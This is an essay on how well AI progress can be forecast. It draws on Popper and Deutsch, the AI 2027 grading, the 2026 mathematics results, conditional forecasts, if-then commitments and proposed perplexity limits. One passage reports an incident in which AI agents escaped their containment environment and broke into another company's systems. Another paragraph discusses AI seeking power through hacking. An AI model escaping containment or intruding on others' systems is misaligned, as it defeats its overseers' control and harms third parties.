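*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it gives many dated figures. In February 2026, two of its writers published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026). They concluded that the things they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, progress in the nine months after the scenario was published equalled about six months of progress in the scenario.

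Lifland and Kokotajlo got this figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, which they think is a worse guide. They graded their own predictions, but they published the spreadsheet, and it includes clear misses. They had expected a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast.

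The grade rose as more results came in. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. This is a good result for a scenario that many critics thought absurdly fast, and it is hard to explain if forecasting AI is impossible. But it mostly concerns the easier part of the forecast, because the scenario's main events do not come until 2027.

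Over the past year, the AI Futures Project's more careful model has forecast AI progress less accurately than its story, *AI 2027*. In November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by then below 4 per cent.

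Their dates have moved accordingly. One of their milestones is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than the AI. At the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave an even chance of this by late 2029. By April he had moved the date to the middle of 2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and by August it was November 2027. People should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, but if a forecaster keeps moving in the same direction, he was probably giving too little weight all along to the outcome he is moving towards.

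### Has anything beaten a straight line?

Over a year or two, no method has clearly done better than extending the recent trend. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between, which was too low because the faster rate continued. He also thinks he misread low scores. A score that starts at half a per cent and doubles every month reaches only 8 per cent after four months, but 64 per cent after seven.

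Todd thinks people who ran AI companies forecast well. He says that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen. They can see models that the public cannot, but they also have products to sell, and their boldest claims have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions by September, and four had failed. One of the failures was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site covers the most attention-grabbing predictions, so they are a poor sample of forecasts in general.

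Extrapolating trends in a straight line works much less well outside the laboratory. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed it in December and found that the technical claims had mostly held up. Kokotajlo had written, more than a year before ChatGPT, that text predictors would turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves, then into agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His claims about politics and culture mostly failed, including his expectation that propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories.

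Popper would have expected this difference, because politics and culture depend far more on ideas nobody has had yet than computing budgets do. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly determine how AI develops. If so, a good forecasting record from the past five years may not continue over the next five.

### From 1 per cent to 100

The ARC-AGI-3 test shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. It consists of small games whose rules the player must work out by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

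That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. The gap between the two set-ups matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do without special help, but even 70 per cent is much higher than the score eight months earlier.

Nobody could have predicted this in March from the scores on ARC-AGI-3 itself, but the history of the previous version could have helped. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8 per cent eighteen months later. Somebody who knew how models had done on earlier tests of this kind could have forecast that they would score highly on the new one within a year or two, without knowing how a model would work out the rules of a single game.

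### Who expected the theorems?

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is the best example of the difference between what machines can do and what they find. In September OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17.4 million lines of code for a computer to check.

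Hardly anyone had forecast this for 2026. In December 2024 Grace's group asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of this class, and the median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer. In 2025 they gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2027, rising to 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50 per cent or more. Todd himself had given 7 per cent by the end of 2027. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that someone at dinner, on the evening before the proof appeared, asked him whether it was still several years away. He told his companion not to be sure of such things any more.

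A few people got the date about right. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted in 2019 that within ten years a computer would solve problems as well as the best human mathematicians, and in 2022 he moved the date to 2026. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct forecast in July 2025. With so many people forecasting, somebody was bound to be right, and Simon had made much the same forecast in 1957. Szegedy's forecast is more impressive than a lucky guess because he worked on the problem. He had argued that machines would learn to translate ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check, and could then practise with reliable feedback.

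Most of the others seem to have thought that success on hard exercises was a poor guide to success on open problems. Todd says he expected a large gap between FrontierMath problems, whose answers somebody already knows, and work that needs a new insight. Deutsch's followers expect a gap there too, but it turned out to be small for mathematical problems that have already been stated.

Nobody could have said in advance which of OpenAI's problems would be solved, and even the total was hard to predict. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a success rate of 9 per cent. In an earlier announcement the rate was 45 per cent, which would have meant about 1,800 results from the new list.

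### Nine quarters

Some of the answers surprised the leading experts. One question was how much work it takes to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers, which computers do constantly. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and by the 2020s others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be exactly 2, as Andreas Maier wrote when he reported the result in November 2026.

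The exponent is 9/4. In October OpenAI published a method that achieves this, and in November it proved that no method can do better. For *n* = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹² steps, the best possible method takes 10⁹, and the experts had hoped for 10⁸. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that over the decades his colleagues were often extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He doubted it only because he saw no strong argument for 2 or any other value.

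A result on multiplying whole numbers was a similar surprise. In 1971 Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that multiplying two numbers with *n* digits takes at least about *n* log *n* steps, and most specialists came to agree. In October OpenAI proved that it can be done in slightly fewer. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the improvement replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. This has no practical use yet, but it disproves the conjecture. Aaronson also lists a problem in quantum computing that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, whose answer is the opposite of what most specialists expected.

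Experts could have predicted any of these answers without contradiction. Everyone could state the question about matrices, and a number between 2 and 2.37 is not a new concept. The experts were wrong because they had little evidence and assumed that a neat answer was a likely one. They were right on other questions. Most mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, so few were surprised that it was true.

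The ideas inside the proofs were harder to predict. In October OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems it is infeasible to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had tried to prove it for most of her career and never doubted that it was true. She found that the proof rests on a bizarre new code, unlike either of the ones specialists had been using. She was right about the conjecture but could not foresee that code, and foreseeing it would have given her a large part of the proof.

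Aaronson has since made his own forecast. He feels that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in his field, is not far off. The conjecture is, roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. He has no outline of a proof and bases his forecast on the pace of progress over the past few weeks, in which AI proved a related conjecture that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

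## Are conditional forecasts enough to act on?

Most good forecasts of AI have looked only a year or two ahead, but laws, power stations and research programmes take longer. Popper thought people could plan without prophecies by relying on predictions of what will follow if certain conditions hold. In his 1948 lecture, he gave the example of an economist who predicts that a black market will develop if goods are scarce and the government controls prices but doesn't punish offenders effectively. A minister considering price controls can use this advice even though the economist doesn't predict that any country will meet those conditions.

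### When long-range prediction works

A conditional prediction becomes unconditional when somebody establishes that its condition holds, as happens with predictions of eclipses. In another of Popper's examples, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict that the patient will develop a certain kind of rash. Little can interfere in the few days before the rash appears.

Over longer periods much more can interfere, so Popper limited long-range prophecy to systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Outside events hardly disturb an isolated system. A stationary system keeps working in the same way. A recurrent system repeats itself, so people can check their predictions against earlier cycles. The solar system nearly meets all three conditions, but even there, an error of fifteen metres in the earth's position today would make it impossible to predict where on its orbit the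 earth will be in a little over a hundred million years. Popper also accepted that societies repeat themselves to some extent. New tyrannies tend to arise in similar ways, so a historian who has studied several may see another coming.

The AI industry does badly on all three counts. It depends on investors, electricity supplies and export rules, its methods change every few years, and nobody has observed an earlier AI industry from start to finish. A single training run is much more predictable, because engineers keep the design, the data and the number of chips more or less fixed for a few months and have already done many smaller runs in the same way. That is probably why OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss so accurately, but it is no reason to trust a forecast of what the industry will be doing in 2040.

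### The climate comparison

Max Daniel asked Masrani why longtermists could not rely on Popper's conditional predictions, since people who plan for climate change have nothing better. Masrani answered that climatologists have physical laws, while AI forecasters have only trends. His answer is true of only one part of a climate forecast.

Physics can be used to estimate how much the world will warm if people emit a certain amount of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates about 0.45 degrees for every trillion tonnes, roughly 25 years of emissions at the present rate. Physics cannot predict how much people will emit, so the IPCC describes several paths without saying how likely each one is. In its 2021 report, the central estimate of warming by the end of the century was 1.8 degrees on a path of low emissions and 4.4 degrees on the highest.

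Which path people take depends on inventions. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper in the 2010s, which is one reason many researchers now think the highest path unlikely. Daniel added that a planner choosing a climate policy would want to know about batteries, nuclear fusion and relations between America and China in 2050. All of these are as hard to predict as anything in AI.

Masrani has the stronger argument about the physics. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* stresses that even the firmest climate findings are modest. The IPCC was certain that greenhouse gases keep the earth warmer than it would otherwise be, and that adding more will warm it further. Climate scientists were much less sure of their detailed models. In a 2008 survey that Masrani quotes from Nate Silver, only 19 per cent thought the models did a good job of predicting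 sea-level rise fifty years ahead. AI forecasters have nothing as firm as the IPCC's two findings. Daniel's conditional forecast of the price of a brain's worth of computing is sound arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether anyone would know how to make that much computing power think. Scaling laws relate computing to loss, but nobody has an equally reliable rule relating loss to the abilities people care about.

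So the assumptions behind a conditional forecast are uncertain in both fields for the same reason, but climatologists can predict much more reliably what follows from them. Their conditional forecasts can hold for a century, but one about AI may be out of date when somebody invents a new training method.

A forecaster can always make a conditional forecast more certain by adding conditions. If somebody builds a machine that can outwit everyone, it has the goal of getting rid of people, and nobody can switch it off, people will almost certainly die. But all the difficult questions are about whether those conditions will hold, so a government that accepts the forecast has learned very little.

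### What happens to the "if"

Planners usually want to know whether something will happen, and not only whether it will happen if something else does. Probability theory connects the two. For any event E and condition C,

P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not-C) × P(not-C),

where P(E|C) is the probability of E if C holds.

Imagine a government that wants to know the chance that criminals using AI agents will black out a large city by 2031. Its advisers think this depends largely on whether companies keep increasing the computing behind their best models at the present rate. They put the chance of a blackout at 30 per cent if companies do this and 10 per cent if they don't, and they think the two cases equally likely. Then

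P(E) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Popper's argument still applies to the advisers' forecasts, because both P(C) and the conditional probabilities depend on future knowledge. Companies will go on buying chips only if they expect their models to earn enough, which depends on what researchers discover in the meantime. They may also stop because somebody has found a way to train equally good models cheaply. In that case the figure of 10 per cent would be too low, because criminals could have dangerous agents without the extra computing.

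But the government may not need to know P(C). The formula simplifies to

P(E) = 0.1 + 0.2 × P(C),

so if the advisers' other figures are roughly right, the chance of a blackout is between 10 and 30 per cent whatever companies do. Suppose a blackout would cost £10 billion and better protection for the grid would prevent it. If the protection costs £500 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a blackout is above 5 per cent, so the government should buy it without waiting to find out about chips. If it costs £2 billion, the chance has to be above 20 per cent, and the decision turns on whether P(C) is more than a half. Conditional forecasts are enough to act on when the same action makes sense whether or not the condition holds. Cheap precautions often pass this test and expensive ones often fail it.

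### Trees of conditions

The government in this example already knew which condition to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which conditions matter most for the risk of extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, held between May 2022 and October 2023. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would reduce the world's population to below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would greatly change this estimate. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a branching tree.

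The researchers turned these events into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have had to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI that had sought power, for example by hacking or taking control of bank accounts. Another is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done things such as stopping at least 5 per cent of adults from voting in a national election.

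The formula for P(E) also limits what a forecaster can consistently say about such events. The experts put the risk of extinction at 17 per cent on average. If one of them thinks that an event with a 10 per cent chance would double this to 34 per cent, then the risk if the event does not happen must be

(0.17 − 0.1 × 0.34) / 0.9 ≈ 0.15.

An expert who would be much more worried after a disaster should therefore become slightly less worried as time passes without one.

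Eight superforecasters then said how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer was expected to shift that estimate, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people responding ineffectively, scored 6.3 per cent. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, scored 0.27 per cent, so superforecasters could learn the result and hardly change their minds. The experts were more interested in whether anyone had built advanced AI that does what people want.

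With only eight forecasters, these results are suggestive at best. The interviewees were either experts who were very worried about AI or superforecasters who were not, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry. The scores also depend on people's predictions of their own future opinions. A forecaster who says a rigged election would double her estimate may find a reason not to change it if one happens. The researchers suggest checking this as the questions begin to close in 2030.

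Even the best question would remove only a small part of the uncertainty, and the tree has no branches for events that none of the 24 interviewees thought of. The tree is still useful to a government deciding what to watch. These superforecasters would learn more from reports of serious harm and of failed attempts to stop it than from another record score on a test.

### The Oedipus effect

Predictions about society can also change what they predict. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the Greek myth in which an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. The prophecy leads his parents to abandon him as a baby to prevent the killing, so he grows up without knowing who his father is and later kills him in a quarrel, thinking him a stranger.

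A prediction can also prevent the predicted event. Popper's example was a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believed it would sell on the third day, so prices would fall a day early.

Warnings about AI may have worked in both ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning people about AGI, had done more than anyone else to speed it up. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Both companies are now trying to build AGI, though Altman may have been teasing an opponent when he gave Yudkowsky so much credit.

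Successful warnings are harder to identify because little of the predicted harm occurs. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented failures or the danger had always been small. If AI turns out to be safe, they will probably have the same argument about the warnings of the 2020s.

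Warnings may also have less effect than either story suggests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI did pause parts of its work on new models, but Axios attributes the pause to an incident in August 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

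A forecaster can allow for the Oedipus effect by making the warning conditional, as William Crookes did when he wrote about wheat and fertiliser. If she says that agents will break into other companies' systems *unless* developers contain them better, and they do, a year without break-ins neither refutes nor confirms her forecast. Popper wanted predictions that could fail, and nobody can test what would have happened without the precautions. Researchers can sometimes address this by creating the condition on a small scale, for example by releasing an agent into a sealed copy of a company's network.

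### Small steps

Since people cannot foresee all the effects of what they do, Popper wanted them to act in ways that let them discover those effects. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes his description of a piecemeal engineer who, like Socrates, knows how little he knows. The engineer may have ideals for society as a whole, but he makes one small adjustment at a time and compares the result with what he expected. Popper's examples were a new kind of tax, a new type of life insurance and a reform of the penal system. A government that rebuilds everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, and it ends up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning".

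OpenAI did something similar when it released GPT-2 in 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published four versions of increasing size over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. It found little misuse and went ahead with the largest version.

The usual objection is that trial and error works only if people survive their errors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no one to learn. Small risks also add up. If each new generation of AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in fifty generations would be

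1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39,

and the first forty-nine successes might only make people more confident.

A defender can reply that Popper advised against reforms too large for anyone to understand their effects, so a step that might kill everyone would not count as small. This is a fair reading, but it means that somebody has to forecast whether the next model is a small step.

Physicists have faced a decision like this. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying, so they calculated, and correctly concluded that the burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. But in 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 6 million tonnes of TNT, and it reached 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would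 not contribute to the explosion. People who build AI do not have a theory good enough to attempt similar calculations about their own systems.

### If-then commitments

A company can take small steps and still stop before a dangerous one by deciding in advance what would count as dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

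Anthropic acted on such a commitment in May 2025. It had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Its tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. It did not have to predict years earlier when a model would reach that point.

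If-then commitments still need some forecasting, though much less of it. Take a dangerous ability that doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons have done recently. If a company tests its models every six months, the ability can grow by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

between one test and the next. The company should therefore act when a model reaches about a third of the dangerous level. If the safeguards take a year to develop, it has to begin at an eighth. These are trend extrapolations over a year or less, where forecasters have done fairly well.

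Two other problems are harder. A company can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and Popper's argument applies fully to the rest. A company can also change its mind, and a commitment that depends on rivals' restraint gives little protection in a race. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

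### A limit on perplexity

A commitment that many companies share and that depends on a model's general capability might help with both problems. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, proposed one on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give keeping people in control as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of limits and, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, would need safeguards before each step up.

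They have to measure how capable a model is, and Pachocki had suggested a way eight days earlier. His measure, perplexity, is a model's loss expressed as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing among, so a limit on loss is also a limit on perplexity. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from training models to predict a huge amount of text, so perplexity measures the source of their abilities. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to see how far the company has got.

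Under his proposal, a company would not cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Nobody can say today what researchers will have to discover to reach the milestone, or when they will discover it, but the proposal is ingenious because companies that agree to wait don't need to know.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures too and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning,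 which it would not cover.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence about the size of this gap. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models are similar, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, since companies would move their researchers to work the cap didn't restrict.

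The dispute is again about the difference between loss and ability. Loss is an attractive limit because engineers can measure it exactly and predict it before they train a model, but people are worried about what models can do. Abilities have improved as loss has fallen while companies were trying to improve both. Once a limit gives companies a reason to improve abilities without lowering the loss, that relation may no longer hold, much as a forecast of share prices can fail when investors act on it. Kaplan notes that Pachocki wanted to base the limits on other measurements as well as loss, and direct tests of dangerous abilities would be the obvious additions.

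### Preparing for surprises

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They distrust estimates of extinction risk and would rather prepare society for harm than limit what models can do. They recommend resilience, by which they mean acting now to become better able to cope with unexpected developments.

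Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to explain why they don't want to rely on controlling the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the person asking is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and bank checks on unusual payments work whether the fraud is carried out by a person or a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor also want companies to report incidents, governments to hire people who understand AI, and the law to protect whistleblowers. These measures would be useful if AI advanced quickly and would do little harm if it did not, much like the cheap protection for the power grid, which was worth buying whatever happened to the supply of chips.

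"AI as Normal Technology" opposes keeping powerful models in a few companies' hands. If only three companies may build such models, a flaw in one of them affects a large part of the world at once, and the companies gain a great deal of power. This is a serious drawback of strict limits, and people who expect AI to be a normal technology have no reason to accept it. But that expectation is itself a forecast, and the evidence of 2026 is mixed, since AI solved famous mathematical problems decades before most researchers expected and has so far had little effect on employment.

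Resilience and if-then commitments can work together for most harms. A hospital that can go back to paper records will survive a cyber-attack even if every company's tests failed to flag the model used in it. Resilience can't help after a catastrophe that nobody survives, so people have to rely on stopping in time. Whether they should accept expensive limits to do that depends on how likely they think such a catastrophe is, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply that probability.

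## Does the argument count against optimism too?

Popper's argument covers good discoveries as well as bad ones. If nobody today can say what people will have learned about AI by 2050, nobody can say that they will have learned to control it. An optimist who promises they will is as much a prophet, in Deutsch's sense, as a pessimist who says they won't. Yet many people who use the argument against warnings about AI then make reassuring forecasts themselves.

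### Reassuring forecasts

In an Effective Altruism Forum essay about *AI 2027*, a follower of Deutsch and Hall argues that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, even in principle, and then describes what progress will look like. The writer says that AI systems will take over narrow mental tasks and help people with the rest. They will not cause lasting unemployment, and they will not become creative until somebody makes a breakthrough in understanding minds. The writer thinks the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer, but recognisably human.

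Whether optimistic forecasts about AI come true also depends on discoveries nobody has made. For example, whether AI causes lasting unemployment depends on what future systems can do and on whether people invent new kinds of work that those systems can't do. Optimists can add "probably" to a forecast so that it expresses only a degree of belief, but pessimists can do the same.

Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* defends more carefully the claim that AGI will not come from present methods. The blogger, an admirer of Deutsch, expects superhuman tools for tasks with clear rules and quick feedback, such as Go, but not a general agent that can cope with ordinary life. He thinks such an agent needs a lasting state in which to pursue its goals, a continuing reward signal and some way of acting on the world. He admits that his view of what makes an agent is only "a strong hunch".

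He also quotes Ben Chugg on a theorem that people often cite for the other side. The theorem is that for any reasonably well-behaved mathematical function, some neural network approximates it as closely as one likes, so if the brain computes a function, a network could match it. Chugg answers that the network might have to be exponentially large, and that the theorem has no bearing on the networks companies train. Chugg is right, but his answer only removes a bad argument that present methods must succeed, and no known theorem shows that they must fail.

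Even if AGI needs a missing idea, it may not be far off. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within weeks of Rutherford's speech dismissing atomic power as "moonshine". Somebody might have the missing idea next month or in two hundred years, and a Popperian has less justification than anyone for saying which, because Popperians hold that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted.

Others are confident that researchers will solve the safety problems in time. Among them are Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who replied in November 2025 to the charge that their work on AI will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offer parables and vague theory instead of evidence. Even if that complaint is fair, it is not evidence that researchers will find methods of control before they need them.

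### Suspending judgement and denying

People can believe a forecast, deny it or suspend judgement. Where Popper's argument applies, it supports only suspending judgement. If nobody can know that AGI will arrive by 2075, because that depends on undiscovered ideas, then nobody can know that it won't. Anyone who prefers probabilities has to accept that

P(AGI by 2075) + P(no AGI by 2075) = 1,

so a person who makes the first number tiny is making a confident forecast about the next half-century.

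Masrani's dismissal of "AGI in the next 50 years" as completely nonsensical could mean that he refuses to judge the forecast or that he thinks it is false. Taken literally, it is a refusal to judge, and the forecast that we will *not* have AGI in the next fifty years is just as nonsensical. His argument supports only this literal reading. But he also put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture, which suggests that he thinks doom won't happen, since most people who make that comparison don't believe in the Rapture.

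The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare. A ship's captain in 1700 could not forecast the weather a week ahead and had no reason to expect a storm on any particular day, but it would have been foolish to leave his spare sails behind for that reason.

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, Masrani warns that people who claim to know the future excuse themselves from responsibility for the present. If they believe a superintelligence is bound to arrive and solve everything, they can see little point in working on disease or poverty now. His warning applies equally to someone who is sure that researchers will make AI safe, since that person has little reason to fund the research.

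### What Deutsch means by optimism

Deutsch has a good defence against the charge that he is a prophet of progress. The science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, asked him whether he was still as optimistic as when he wrote *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch replied that by optimism he means that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that people can attain this knowledge by reason and science. War is one of his examples. Only the laws of physics can make a problem permanently impossible to solve, so people *can* end war, but it does not follow that they will.

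Deutsch was just as careful in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that we won't start declining tomorrow. When Patel asked about the next seven hundred years, Deutsch said he saw no reason why people should stop solving problems, but he did not want to prophesy.

The principle is difficult to test. Deutsch told Patel that a closely related claim, that people can solve every interesting problem, is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. He defends it by asking anyone who calls a problem insoluble to explain why, as logicians have done for mathematical statements that nobody can prove or disprove. This is a fair demand, but the principle doesn't imply that people will solve a problem in time. Deutsch told Walker that a comet from an unexpected direction could arrive before we have the nuclear-powered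 spaceships we would need to deflect it. People could learn to build such ships, but perhaps not in the year or so before the comet arrived. Similarly, people might be able to develop methods for controlling a dangerous AI, but not soon enough.

Deutsch told Horgan that he is also optimistic in the sense that he expects progress to continue. This is a forecast, and his exchange with Walker about immortality shows how he would defend it. He granted that a claim that ageing will end by a certain date would be prophecy. He added that even "I expect this to happen" is a mistake if the context makes it mean "I predict", though it is acceptable as a description of his own conjecture. Some microbes do not age, and the processes that kill people all look like damage that somebody could repair with enough knowledge. But he allowed that biologists might discover a deep reason why people have to age.

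By this standard, Deutsch may expect progress to continue, as long as he offers this as a conjecture. But a pessimist may expect AI to kill everyone on the same terms. Toby Ord stressed that his figure of one in six was not a precise estimate, so he too can say it describes what he expects. Critics then have to compare the explanations behind the two expectations, rather than dismiss either one just by calling it prophecy.

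### Are forecasts biased towards pessimism?

In his 2011 talk to the Oxford Transhumanists, Deutsch argued that people who try to foresee the unforeseeable end up too pessimistic because they can see current problems but not future solutions. Vladimir Nesov, who posted a critical summary of the talk in *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, asked how anyone could know this. If the future is unknowable, nobody can compare the forecasts with it to tell which way they are biased.

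Nesov also accused Deutsch of repeating a mistake that Deutsch himself had just criticised, because Deutsch went on to describe future technology in terms of ideas people already have. Nesov at first took Deutsch to be promising that we would all live happily ever after, but he soon noticed that this contradicted Deutsch's idea and corrected his own wording. He agreed with a commenter who wrote that optimism requires only that people *can* live happily ever after if they learn how.

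In reply to the main objection, Deutsch could point to how past forecasts turned out. Malthus did not foresee artificial fertiliser, and his forecast was too gloomy. But forecasters cannot foresee future problems either. Around 1930 chemists replaced the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed harmless. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these could destroy the ozone layer. A forecast of the new refrigerators' effects based on what was known in 1930 would have been too optimistic.

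Deutsch's reading of history also counts against the idea of a general bias. He told Walker that nineteenth-century writers were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it, and that a rigid pessimism became common in the twentieth. If so, the bias comes from intellectual fashion, and critics have to find out its direction in each case. Recent forecasters of AI capabilities have mostly expected too little progress. Correcting this pessimism about technology would not reassure people who think the technology is dangerous.

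### Bostrom's urn

Some Popperians think good and bad discoveries should not be treated alike, because knowledge tends to protect the people who have it. Deutsch makes this argument against Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions. A black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it, unless governments take extraordinary measures to prevent this. Bostrom's example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make at home from cheap materials. Such a bomb turned out to be impossible, but nobody knew that before physicists understood nuclear reactions.

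Deutsch answers that every white ball people take out reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient. The effect could be large, for example in an urn with 90 white balls and 10 black ones, from which people draw ten times without putting anything back.

| What each white ball does | Chance that all ten are white |
|---|---|
| Removes one black ball | 54% |
| Has no effect on the others | 33% |
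| Adds one black ball | 21% |

If Deutsch is right, people who survive ten draws are safe forever, because no black balls remain. In the last case, they face twenty black balls, twice as many as they started with. Deutsch told Patel that the very next ball might be the black one, but that every argument that it *will* be is fallacious.

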